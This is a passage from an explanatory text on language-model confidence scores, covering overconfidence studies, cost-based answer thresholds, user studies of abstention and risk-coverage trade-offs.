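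The average error in people's estimates for the sketches fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36 after they did the task, while ChatGPT-4's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Haiku was the only model whose estimates improved in both of its tasks. People were no better than the models at judging single answers to the two-option questions, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52, so the low values in the table may be partly due to questions that gave both people and models little basis for judging their answers.

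Cash and colleagues collected these data between November 2023 and March 2025, using the best free versions available at the time. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the individual figures do not rank today's chatbots.

Overestimates do practical harm when someone applies a threshold to them. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast episode, Oppenheimer describes asking GPT which publications had more than a 30% chance of accepting an opinion article. He submitted to the ones it named, and about 5% accepted.

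### Choosing which tasks to attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can judge their chances of success before starting a task, and whether they use those judgments well. In the first experiment, they showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt. They then had the models attempt the tasks separately.

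Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and tended to distinguish the tasks better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model received nine programming contracts one at a time and could accept or decline each. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, and half of the contracts overall were solvable.

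If a model accepts a share h of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones, then

expected profit per contract = ½h − ½f = (h − f) / 2.

Accepting every contract or a random half of them gives a profit of zero, because the model accepts solvable and unsolvable contracts at the same rate (h = f). Perfect judgment gives $0.50. A model that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones makes $0.20.

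Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as it gained experience, accepting about half by the fifth contract. Its profit rose although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also greatly increased their profit, again mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

The formula shows why this works only for a model with some discrimination. Such a model can already rank the contracts, but if it is overconfident, it accepts nearly all of them and makes no use of the ranking. When it becomes more selective, it rejects more bad contracts than good ones. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices closely followed a threshold on their stated probabilities. The models were also averse to risk, so a small drop in stated confidence could lead them to accept far fewer contracts. Even after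 repeated failures, every model's average stated chance of success stayed above the true 50%.

The contracts came from 271 tasks that all of the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore do well just by knowing which programming tasks are generally hard, so the experiment could not show whether it knew its own particular strengths. In both experiments, the researchers switched off the hidden reasoning of models that have it, since a model could otherwise solve the task before stating its confidence. The newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025. In a third experiment, models were overconfident on longer tasks too.

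### The right number of attempts on the wrong questions

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of models that judge their overall success well but individual questions badly. They trained small open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger model. To determine which decision was right, they had the model try each question five times, and they counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded.

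One version of Qwen3-4B learned by imitating worked examples. Each example gave the right decision for a question, based on the original model's own attempts at it, and an explanation of that decision written by a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, and the true solvable share was 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Those three percentages determine how the decisions fell, shown here per 1,000 questions:

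| | Solvable | Not solvable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to solve | 716 | 108 | 824 |
| Chose to delegate | 102 | 74 | 176 |
| Total | 818 | 182 | 1,000 |

The model attempted 108 questions it couldn't solve and delegated 102 it could have solved. These errors almost cancel in the total. A model that attempted every question would have made the right decision 81.8% of the time, slightly more often than this one.

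Reinforcement learning worked better. The training program gave a reward of 1 for a decision that matched the model's record on the question and −1 for one that didn't. The resulting model made the right decision 87.8% of the time. It also kept its ability to solve problems, although training a model to judge itself can change that ability. When the researchers trained the same model to output only the decision, its performance on mathematics fell to 13.3% of the original level.

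Better individual decisions also saved work. When Qwen3-4B chose which questions in a mathematics set to delegate to a model with 235 billion parameters, the pair answered 80% of the set correctly. Delegating the same number of questions at random gave 72%. Qwen3-4B alone scored 69%, and the large model alone scored 86%.

Part of this skill may be recognising the type of question. The mathematics set mixed school arithmetic with competition problems, so a model could do fairly well by delegating most of the competition problems. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the decisions within each source, which lowered the score for decision quality by 3.4 to 9.6 points, depending on the model. The models could therefore distinguish between questions from the same source, but much of their score remained after the shuffling.

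### A model's own ability or general difficulty

A model may give hard questions low confidence without knowing anything about itself in particular. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tests this with 20 models and six sets of questions. It compares the models in pairs, using each model's yes-or-no prediction of whether it can answer each question. If these predictions reflect self-knowledge, then when Claude predicts yes and Gemini predicts no, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse.

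The researchers measured the relation between differences in confidence and differences in performance with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the two agree perfectly. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions from which they had removed the supporting passages, and 0.025 on the competition problems of OmniMath. Even this weak relation disappeared when they compared only models with similar accuracy.

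On another mathematics set the relation was stronger, at 0.072, and did not disappear, but it came from pairs of one reasoning model and one other model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models had often started solving it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. That distinction may not matter to a developer who wants a usable score, though starting to solve the problem takes extra computation.

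Thresholds can still be useful despite these findings. A threshold for one model requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones, and an estimate of difficulty shared by all models can achieve that. GPT-4o's confidence on SQuAD, measured as its share of "yes" replies over 20 attempts, had an AUROC of 0.731. The findings are a bigger problem for a system that sends each question to whichever model reports the highest confidence. The average of all the models' yes-or-no judgments predicted GPT-4o's correct answers slightly better than its own judgments did, with an AUROC of 0.751. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average reached 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own judgments.

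The test had limits. Most of the analysis used a single yes or no from each model, which hides any difference between 55% and 95% confidence. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none was trained specifically for this kind of judgment.

Such training seems to make a difference. Yang and colleagues took models trained on mathematics or science and had them decide which of 722 programming problems to attempt. They compared the decisions with each model's own success rate and with that of OLMoE, a model from a different family. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions' correlation with the model's own success was between 0.22 and 0.32. Their correlation with OLMoE's success, after controlling for the model's own, was below 0.10. The decisions therefore contained some information specific to the model. The correlations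 are modest, though, and the study used only one comparison model. A more similar one might have explained more of them.

A poor confidence score can also mean that the model was asked to rate the wrong thing. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, completed 38 kinds of task and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities. Ratings of the effort a task had required, or of the model's ability to do it, usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 AUROC points, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat.

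Moran and Whiting also found unused information in the models' reasoning. On three of the six question sets, a simple classifier that counted text features, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's own repeated judgments.

### Estimating accuracy without marked answers

A company that uses a model on new questions has a confidence score for every answer, but usually nobody has marked the answers. There are two simple ways to estimate accuracy from the scores alone:

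- *Average confidence* takes the mean of all the scores.
- *Average thresholded confidence* counts the share of scores above a threshold. The threshold comes from an earlier set of marked answers, where the share of scores above it equals the accuracy.

Suppose the model in the running example answers 100 new questions, with 20 answers at 0.95, 20 at 0.80, 30 at 0.60 and 30 at 0.40. The average confidence is 0.65. If answers at each level are right as often as before, the accuracy is also 65%, and the company has correctly detected that the new questions are harder. With the model that always gives 0.76, the estimated accuracy would still be 76%. That estimate was exact only for questions as hard as the original ones, so poor confidence scores for single answers eventually make the overall estimate wrong too.

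*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the thresholded method and tested it mostly on image classifiers. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It doesn't need calibrated scores, because halving every score would halve the threshold and leave the estimate unchanged, but it needs scores that take many different values. In the running example, accuracy is 76%, but with only four confidence levels, the share of answers at or above the threshold can only be 40%, 65%, 85% or 100%, so no threshold gives a share of 76%. Language models that keep stating the same few round numbers have this problem.

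Fixing the threshold in advance can bias the accuracy estimate. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) describes a method that predicts the probability of an error for each answer and counts every probability above 0.5 as an error. In the running example, this would count only the 15 answers with a confidence of 0.40. The estimated accuracy would be 85%, nine points too high, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. The study aims to rank subjects by how well a model does on them, so the bias matters less as long as it is similar for every subject.

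All of these methods fail when the relation between confidence and correctness changes. If only 40 of the 100 new answers were right, with the same scores, the average confidence would still be 65%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* shows how this happens with real models. Its 11 models, from 2024 and 2025, had an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, so a company might decide to subtract nine points from every estimate. But the study also asked the models to predict a person's age at death to within a given margin, and used official life tables to work out the true chance of success:

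| Margin | Average confidence | Actual chance of success | Confidence minus nine points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 71.5% |

The correction leaves the estimate for the hard questions far too high and makes the estimate for the easy questions less accurate. Confidence rose as the questions got easier, but not by enough.

Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, finding a model's accuracy on unlabelled data of a new kind is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that data. Any method that works therefore relies on an assumption about how the new questions differ from the old ones, whether or not its users state it.

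One possible assumption is that different models behave alike. *Operadic consistency* (2026) uses a measure of how consistent a model's answers are on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The study fitted a straight line,

accuracy ≈ a × consistency rate + b,

to eleven models whose accuracy was known, and used it to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. After repeating this for each of the twelve models, the average error was about three percentage points. The method needs no marked answers from the new model, but it does need the other models' accuracy on the same set of questions. It can therefore save work when a new model takes an old test, but it can't estimate accuracy on questions that nobody has ever marked.

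A model's accuracy on one task can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a related task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had models predict one column of a data table from the others, and tested whether their performance on columns with known values could be used to forecast their performance on a column with unknown values. The forecasts were poor for every model tested, because performance varied widely between columns of the same table.

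Marking a random sample of the new answers avoids these assumptions. If the accuracy is 76%, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, and an estimate from 400 answers has one of about 2.1 points.

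## How does a threshold decide what the user sees, and how high should it be?

A confidence threshold works as a gate between the model and the user. The software applies it in five steps:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The model drafts an answer, which the user can't see yet.
3. The software gives the draft a local score.
4. It compares the score with the threshold.
5. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software shows the answer. Otherwise it rejects the draft and does something else.

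Suppose a model drafts "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the draft scores 0.70. The user sees the answer if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.80. *Confidence as Control*, Li, Zhou and colleagues' survey of how systems use confidence scores, adds an optional step in which the software converts the raw score into a more useful one, such as a calibrated probability, before comparing it with the threshold.

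### A commercial gate

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gate of this kind in Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. The gate checks answers that a model should base on a supplied document. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, each response gets a grounding score, which measures whether the document supports it, and a relevance score, which measures whether it addresses the question. For example, a document might say that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. If the user asks about Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score.

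The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. If both thresholds are 0.7, the software blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either, and the user sees a message the developer wrote in advance. The developer can also have the software report low scores without blocking anything. If the application displays text as the model writes it, the user may read an irrelevant response before the software flags it.

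AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for conversation and reasoning with one of its two versions of the check. The two versions can score the same response differently, so AWS advises developers who switch versions to test their thresholds on their own data. A threshold of 0.7 can therefore be stricter with one scoring method than with another. The grounding score measures only whether a response agrees with the document, so a response that repeats an error in the document can pass.

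### What happens after a rejection

| What the software does | What it costs the user |
|---|---|
| Says "I don't know" | The user gets no answer, even if the draft was right |
| Shows the draft with a warning | The user has to check it, and may rely on an error |
| Asks a clarifying question | Some time, with no benefit if the question was already clear |
| Searches for evidence and tries again | A delay, and the search may find nothing useful |
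| Asks a stronger model | A delay and usually a higher price |
| Asks a person | Often the longest wait, and the person's time |

The best choice depends on why the score is low. A search can supply a missing fact, but it can't reveal what the user meant by an ambiguous question. The last three options produce a new answer, which may also be wrong, so the software may need to score that one too.

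Asking a person is practical only if it happens rarely. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, designed a system that decides whether wildlife photographs contain an animal and passes about 1% of them to people. At ten seconds per image, they estimate that people would review about 1,000 images a month in three hours, instead of 109,000 in 302 hours. They also estimate that an easy image takes only one second. At that speed, reviewing everything would take closer to 30 hours, and the saving would still be large but about a tenth of the size.

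### Deriving the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a withheld one earns 0. If an answer has a probability c of being right, the expected value of showing it is

c − k(1 − c).

This is positive when c is greater than k / (1 + k), so the best threshold is

t = k / (1 + k), or equivalently k = t / (1 − t).

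A threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a penalty of 9, so anyone who chooses a threshold also implicitly chooses a penalty. Evaluators can use the same penalties to grade models that may decline to answer.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely category is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

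The running example confirms the formula. Each net score below is the number of right answers shown minus k times the number of wrong ones.

| Lowest score shown | Right | Wrong | Net, k = 1 | Net, k = 3 | Net, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (all answers) | 76 | 24 | 52 | 4 | −140 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 15 | **55** | 25 | −65 |
| 0.80 | 58 | 7 | 51 | **37** | −5 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 32 | **20** |

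The formula gives thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 for the three penalties, and each one selects the row with the highest net score. The penalty doesn't have to be exact, because showing answers with scores of 0.80 or more is the best policy for any penalty between 1.5 and 4. If the penalty is above 19, the best policy is to show nothing.

A withheld answer isn't always worth zero. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a more general formula:

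t = B / (A + B),

where A is the benefit of showing a right answer instead of withholding it, and B is the benefit of withholding a wrong answer instead of showing it. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the software sends rejected questions to a specialist, whose answers are worth 0.6 points on average after subtracting the cost of the specialist's time. Then A = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and B = 0.6 + 3 = 3.6, so the best threshold is 0.90 instead of 0.75. In the running example, the 40 answers shown earn 32 points and the specialist earns 36 on the other 60 questions, for a total of 68. With a threshold of 0.75 the total would be 58.

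The threshold should therefore be higher when the user has a good alternative to the model's answer, and lower when a rejection harms the user. If each rejection lost the user 0.6 points, the best threshold would be 0.60.

The specialist can add value only on the questions that the software rejects, and those may be hard for people too. Bondi and colleagues tested people on photographs that their system had handed over to people. Without seeing the system's prediction, participants were right about 66.3% of the images that the system had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

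### When the score is overconfident

The formula works only if c is the true chance that the answer is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes several thresholds related to the data classes.

Suppose the software gave the four groups of answers in the running example scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, instead of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. With a penalty of 9 and a threshold of 0.90, it would show 65 answers instead of 40. The net score would be −5 instead of 20, which is worse than showing nothing.

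There are two ways to repair this, and both require a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers:

- *Recalibrating the score.* In the calibration set, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.95 are right, so the software replaces 0.95 with 0.80, and does the same for the other scores. The threshold of 0.90 then works as intended.
- *Choosing the cut-off directly.* The developer leaves the scores alone, calculates the net score for every possible cut-off and picks the best one, which is 0.99 here.

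Recalibrated scores work with any penalty, but a developer who sets the cut-off directly has to reset it whenever the penalty changes. Neither method improves the ranking of the answers.

With scores that take many values, developers often recalibrate by fitting a curve:

new score = σ(α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β),

where p is the old score, σ is the same function as in the formula for probes, and α and β come from the calibration set. If α is 0.5 and β is −1, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.62.

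### Letting the model decide

A developer can also tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer, instead of applying a threshold outside the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of them. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

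The researchers then applied the threshold k / (1 + k) outside the models, using the confidence each model had stated. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models they report. Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But every model still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better. Overconfidence is the likely reason, since Gemini 3 Flash had an expected calibration error of 0.50 on these questions. An outside gate can apply the penalty correctly, but it still depends on the models' confidence scores. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to penalties.

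Another problem is that a model's stated confidence may mostly reflect its decision to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examines GPT-4o's numerical confidence on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Whether the model chose to answer accounts for 17% of the variation in confidence, and whether its answer was right accounts for 0.5%. A threshold on such a score would largely repeat a decision the model has already made. For Qwen 3, a score based on token probabilities showed the opposite pattern, with 2% of the variation depending on the choice to answer and 14% on correctness.

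### Training the model or training a selector

Can training teach a model to decline at the right times? Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared three approaches in October 2026, using the open model Qwen3-14B and short factual questions:

- *Reinforcement learning* trained the model to give an answer or reply "IDK". There were four variants of the training.
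- *A calibrated filter* left the model unchanged. It used the P(True) score described earlier, recalibrated on 500 questions.
- *A learned selector* also left the answers unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,000 marked answers to estimate whether a draft was right, and then recalibrated its scores.

At a threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0. This is the scoring rule from the derivation above, multiplied by 1 − t. The results below combine tests at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the researchers had left out of the reinforcement learning. TriviaQA is the set of trivia questions used in training, and NQ-Open is a different question dataset.

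| Method | TriviaQA: points per 100 questions | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | +0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 |
| Filter before recalibration | −7.52 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.94 |
| Calibrated filter | +2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | +4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 |
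| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Recalibration alone turned the filter's loss on TriviaQA into a gain, although its AUROC stayed at 0.78. The selector did better because it also ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85. It showed more answers than the calibrated filter, with fewer errors among them. Fitting the filter's original score to the same 8,000 marked answers didn't improve the filter, so the extra marked answers alone don't explain the selector's advantage.

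The comparisons between reinforcement-learning variants were inconclusive, and the variant that did better changed from one training run to another. One possible difficulty is that the training program compares the reward for each response with the average for the other responses to the same question. If every response gives an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and the reduction cancels out. The model can learn from this penalty only when some of the responses abstain.

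No method did better on NQ-Open than declining to answer every question. At a threshold of 0.65, a well-calibrated selector should be wrong on at most about 35% of the answers it shows, but this one was wrong on 46%. The researchers had calibrated it on TriviaQA, and its scores were too high for the NQ-Open questions.

Some of these apparent errors were right answers that the automatic marker counted as wrong because of their form. After a person partially reviewed the marking with help from ChatGPT, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA was almost unchanged. On NQ-Open, the selector's result moved close enough to zero that the study doesn't show whether answering was better or worse than abstaining.

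The three selector runs took 1.9 hours of training in total, and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours. The two approaches used different amounts of data, so this isn't a fair test of efficiency. A selector also has to score every answer after deployment, a step that isn't needed if the model declines by itself.

### Who should set the threshold?

AWS leaves the choice of threshold to each application's developer. That works well if all the users face similar consequences. Subramani and colleagues treat the threshold as the risk level of a task, such as 0.9 for a program that trades shares and 0.5 for summarising papers for a course project.

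Users of the same application can also have different stakes. Suppose two people ask the 100 questions in the running example, one with a penalty of 1 and the other with a penalty of 9:

| Threshold | First user (k = 1) | Second user (k = 9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 for both | 55 | −65 | −10 |
| 0.75 for both | 51 | −5 | 46 |
| 0.90 for both | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 55 | 20 | 75 |

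If the two users must share a threshold, the best one is 0.83, which comes from their average penalty of 5. It gives the same result as 0.90. But the first user then loses 19 points to protect the second, and separate thresholds avoid this.

The developer can calibrate the scores and let users choose the threshold. This is sensible because the developer has the marked answers and the users know how serious an error would be for them. It is less suitable when an error would mainly harm someone else. If a nurse relies on a wrong drug dose, the patient suffers, so a hospital has good reason to set a minimum threshold that its staff can't lower.

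### Showing the confidence instead of blocking the answer

Software can also show every answer with its score and let users apply their own thresholds. This way, no correct answer is hidden, and the developer doesn't need to know what is at stake for each user. But it works only if users interpret the scores well.

Users can learn to interpret miscalibrated confidence under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI system's answers were right, with almost no information except its confidence, and told them after each judgment whether they had been correct. When the system was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten of 50. When it was underconfident, their accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. Participants had more trouble when high confidence meant that the answer was probably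 wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

Users of real systems rarely get feedback this quick and complete. The scores in the experiment were also unusually informative, because someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

A more realistic test gave less encouraging results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made participants less confident in their own answers, but didn't make them agree with the model more often. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the model. Showing uncertainty for each step of the reasoning led people to check other sources less. None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately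 used typical scores, which often understate the uncertainty of wrong answers, so people might do better with well-calibrated ones.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. A confidence threshold can't tell such answers apart either.

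Blocking has a different drawback: users dislike it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 responses. Participants found right answers most satisfying, then wrong answers, then refusals, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. Adding a short reason to refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were only two, but had no reliable effect when there were four.

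Participants also didn't rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the system sometimes refused. They were right, because the researchers had made half of the remaining answers wrong in every group. A working threshold would lower that share, but the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice. Satisfaction ratings also don't include the later harm from acting on a wrong answer, so a developer who relied on them would probably set the threshold too low.

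Software that passes a question to a person can either show or hide the rejected draft. In the wildlife study, Bondi and colleagues tested four versions of the message on 198 people. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when told that the system had passed the image on but not what it had predicted, and 58.4% of the time when told neither. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult. On images that the system had got wrong, showing only its prediction lowered people's accuracy to 41.9%, from about 51% with the other messages.

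Withholding a prediction can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have any combination of three causes. An AI system predicted whether each cause was present. For one group, it withheld its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and told the clinicians it was leaving those decisions to them. The figures below cover only the predictions withheld from this group.

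| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the system had withheld it | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The system also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold.

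People who know that a system has declined to answer therefore don't always decide as they would without it. If a developer estimates how much a confidence threshold helps by combining the model's past accuracy with the accuracy of people working alone, the estimate may be wrong. The developer needs to test people and the model together.

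## What happens to coverage and errors when the threshold is raised?

Raising the threshold makes the software withhold more answers, including right ones. Two measures introduced earlier describe the result:

coverage = answers shown / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers shown / answers shown

The running example has four possible settings:

| Lowest score shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
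|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (all answers) | 100% | 24 | 24.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 15 | 17.6% | 6 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 65% | 7 | 10.8% | 18 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 2 | 5.0% | 38 | 22 |

Each increase in the threshold loses more right answers per error stopped than the one before. Going from 0.40 to 0.60 stops nine errors and loses six right answers. Going from 0.60 to 0.80 loses 1.5 right answers for every error it stops, and going from 0.80 to 0.95 loses four. That is why 0.80 was the best setting for any penalty between 1.5 and 4. At 0.95, the software stops 22 wrong answers but also withholds 38 right ones, half of the model's 76.

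If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.80 guarantees an expected error rate of at most 20%. Answers that score exactly 0.80 have an error rate of 20%, but the software also shows the answers that score 0.95, so the average confidence of the answers shown is 0.892 and their error rate is 10.8%. The same threshold can give a different error rate on other questions. If only 20 answers scored 0.95 and another 20 scored 0.80, five of the 40 answers shown would be wrong, or 12.5%. If the scores are overconfident, the expected error rate can exceed 20%.

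### What must fall and what need not

Raising the threshold can remove answers but never add any, because every answer that passes a high threshold also passes a lower one. Coverage and the number of wrong answers shown therefore fall or stay the same for any score, even a random one.

Selective risk is different because it is a ratio, and both of its parts shrink. Suppose the software shows n answers, of which w are wrong, and a higher threshold removes m of them, of which v are wrong. The risk falls if

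(w − v) / (n − m) < w / n,

which simplifies to

v / m > w / n.

Raising the threshold lowers the risk only if the removed answers are wrong more often than the answers shown before the change. In the running example, raising it from 0.60 to 0.80 removes 20 answers with an error rate of 40%, compared with 17.6% for all the answers shown at 0.60. With calibrated scores, the removed answers are always the least accurate ones, apart from chance variation, so the risk can't rise.

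The error rate among accepted answers can rise with the threshold if a model makes many confident errors. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. Ten are about popular myths, and it answers them with a confidence of 0.90 but gets four wrong. It answers the other ten with a confidence of 0.60 and gets two wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 halves coverage, from 20 answers to ten, and increases the error rate from 30% to 40%.

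| Lowest score shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (all answers) | 100% | 6 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 4 | 40% |

The higher threshold reduces the number of errors, but a user who reads one of the remaining answers is more likely to be misled.

A threshold can also have this effect on one group of cases while improving the average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts in which a misleading clue often accompanied the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed.

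Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were mixed:

- On photographs labelled by hair colour, its accuracy fell as the threshold rose.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On pairs of sentences, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier withheld half of all its answers, but the accuracy of the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

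Jones and colleagues also prove when accuracy must rise or fall. They give each answer a *margin*, which equals its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. On this scale, a confidence of zero means that the classifier has no preference between two labels. If the margins have a symmetric distribution that also meets a condition on its shape, the direction depends only on the accuracy before any answers are withheld. If that is at least 50%, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy, and if it is below 50%, raising the threshold never improves it. The condition is that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, which is true of the normal distribution. For normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1:

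| Average margin | Accuracy with all answers shown | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

When the average margin is negative, the most confident answers are mostly errors. Training the classifiers to do well on the group they handled worst largely solved the problem, and raising the threshold then helped every group. That method requires a group label for each training example.

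### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. In the running example, the right-hand end of the curve is at 100% coverage and 24% risk. Raising the threshold moves the system left and down the curve, with risk falling to 17.6%, then 10.8%, and finally 5% at 40% coverage.

Two other curves help in judging this one. If the scores were random, the risk would be about 24% at every coverage level, so the curve would be flat. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the software could show all 76 right answers before the first error. For a model with accuracy a, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a formula for this perfect ranking. In terms of risk at coverage c, it is

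risk = 0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a.

| Coverage | Perfect ranking | Running example | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 5.0% | 24% |
| 65% | 0% | 10.8% | 24% |
| 85% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 24% |
| 100% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

At 85% coverage, even a perfect ranking has a risk of 10.6%, because only 76 of the model's 100 answers are right. Better confidence scores could remove the seven percentage points of risk above that level, but only a more accurate model could remove the remaining 10.6%.

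In the running example, no threshold gives a risk below 5%, the error rate at the top score, which is the left-hand end of the curve. Phillips and colleagues call this minimum a *risk floor*. Entropy-based scores missed the 15% target in one of their tests, described earlier, because of such a floor.

### Summarising the curve in one number

A developer who knows what the system has to achieve can read one point off the curve:

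- *Error at fixed coverage* is the selective risk when the software shows a given share of answers. At 65% coverage it is 10.8% in the running example.
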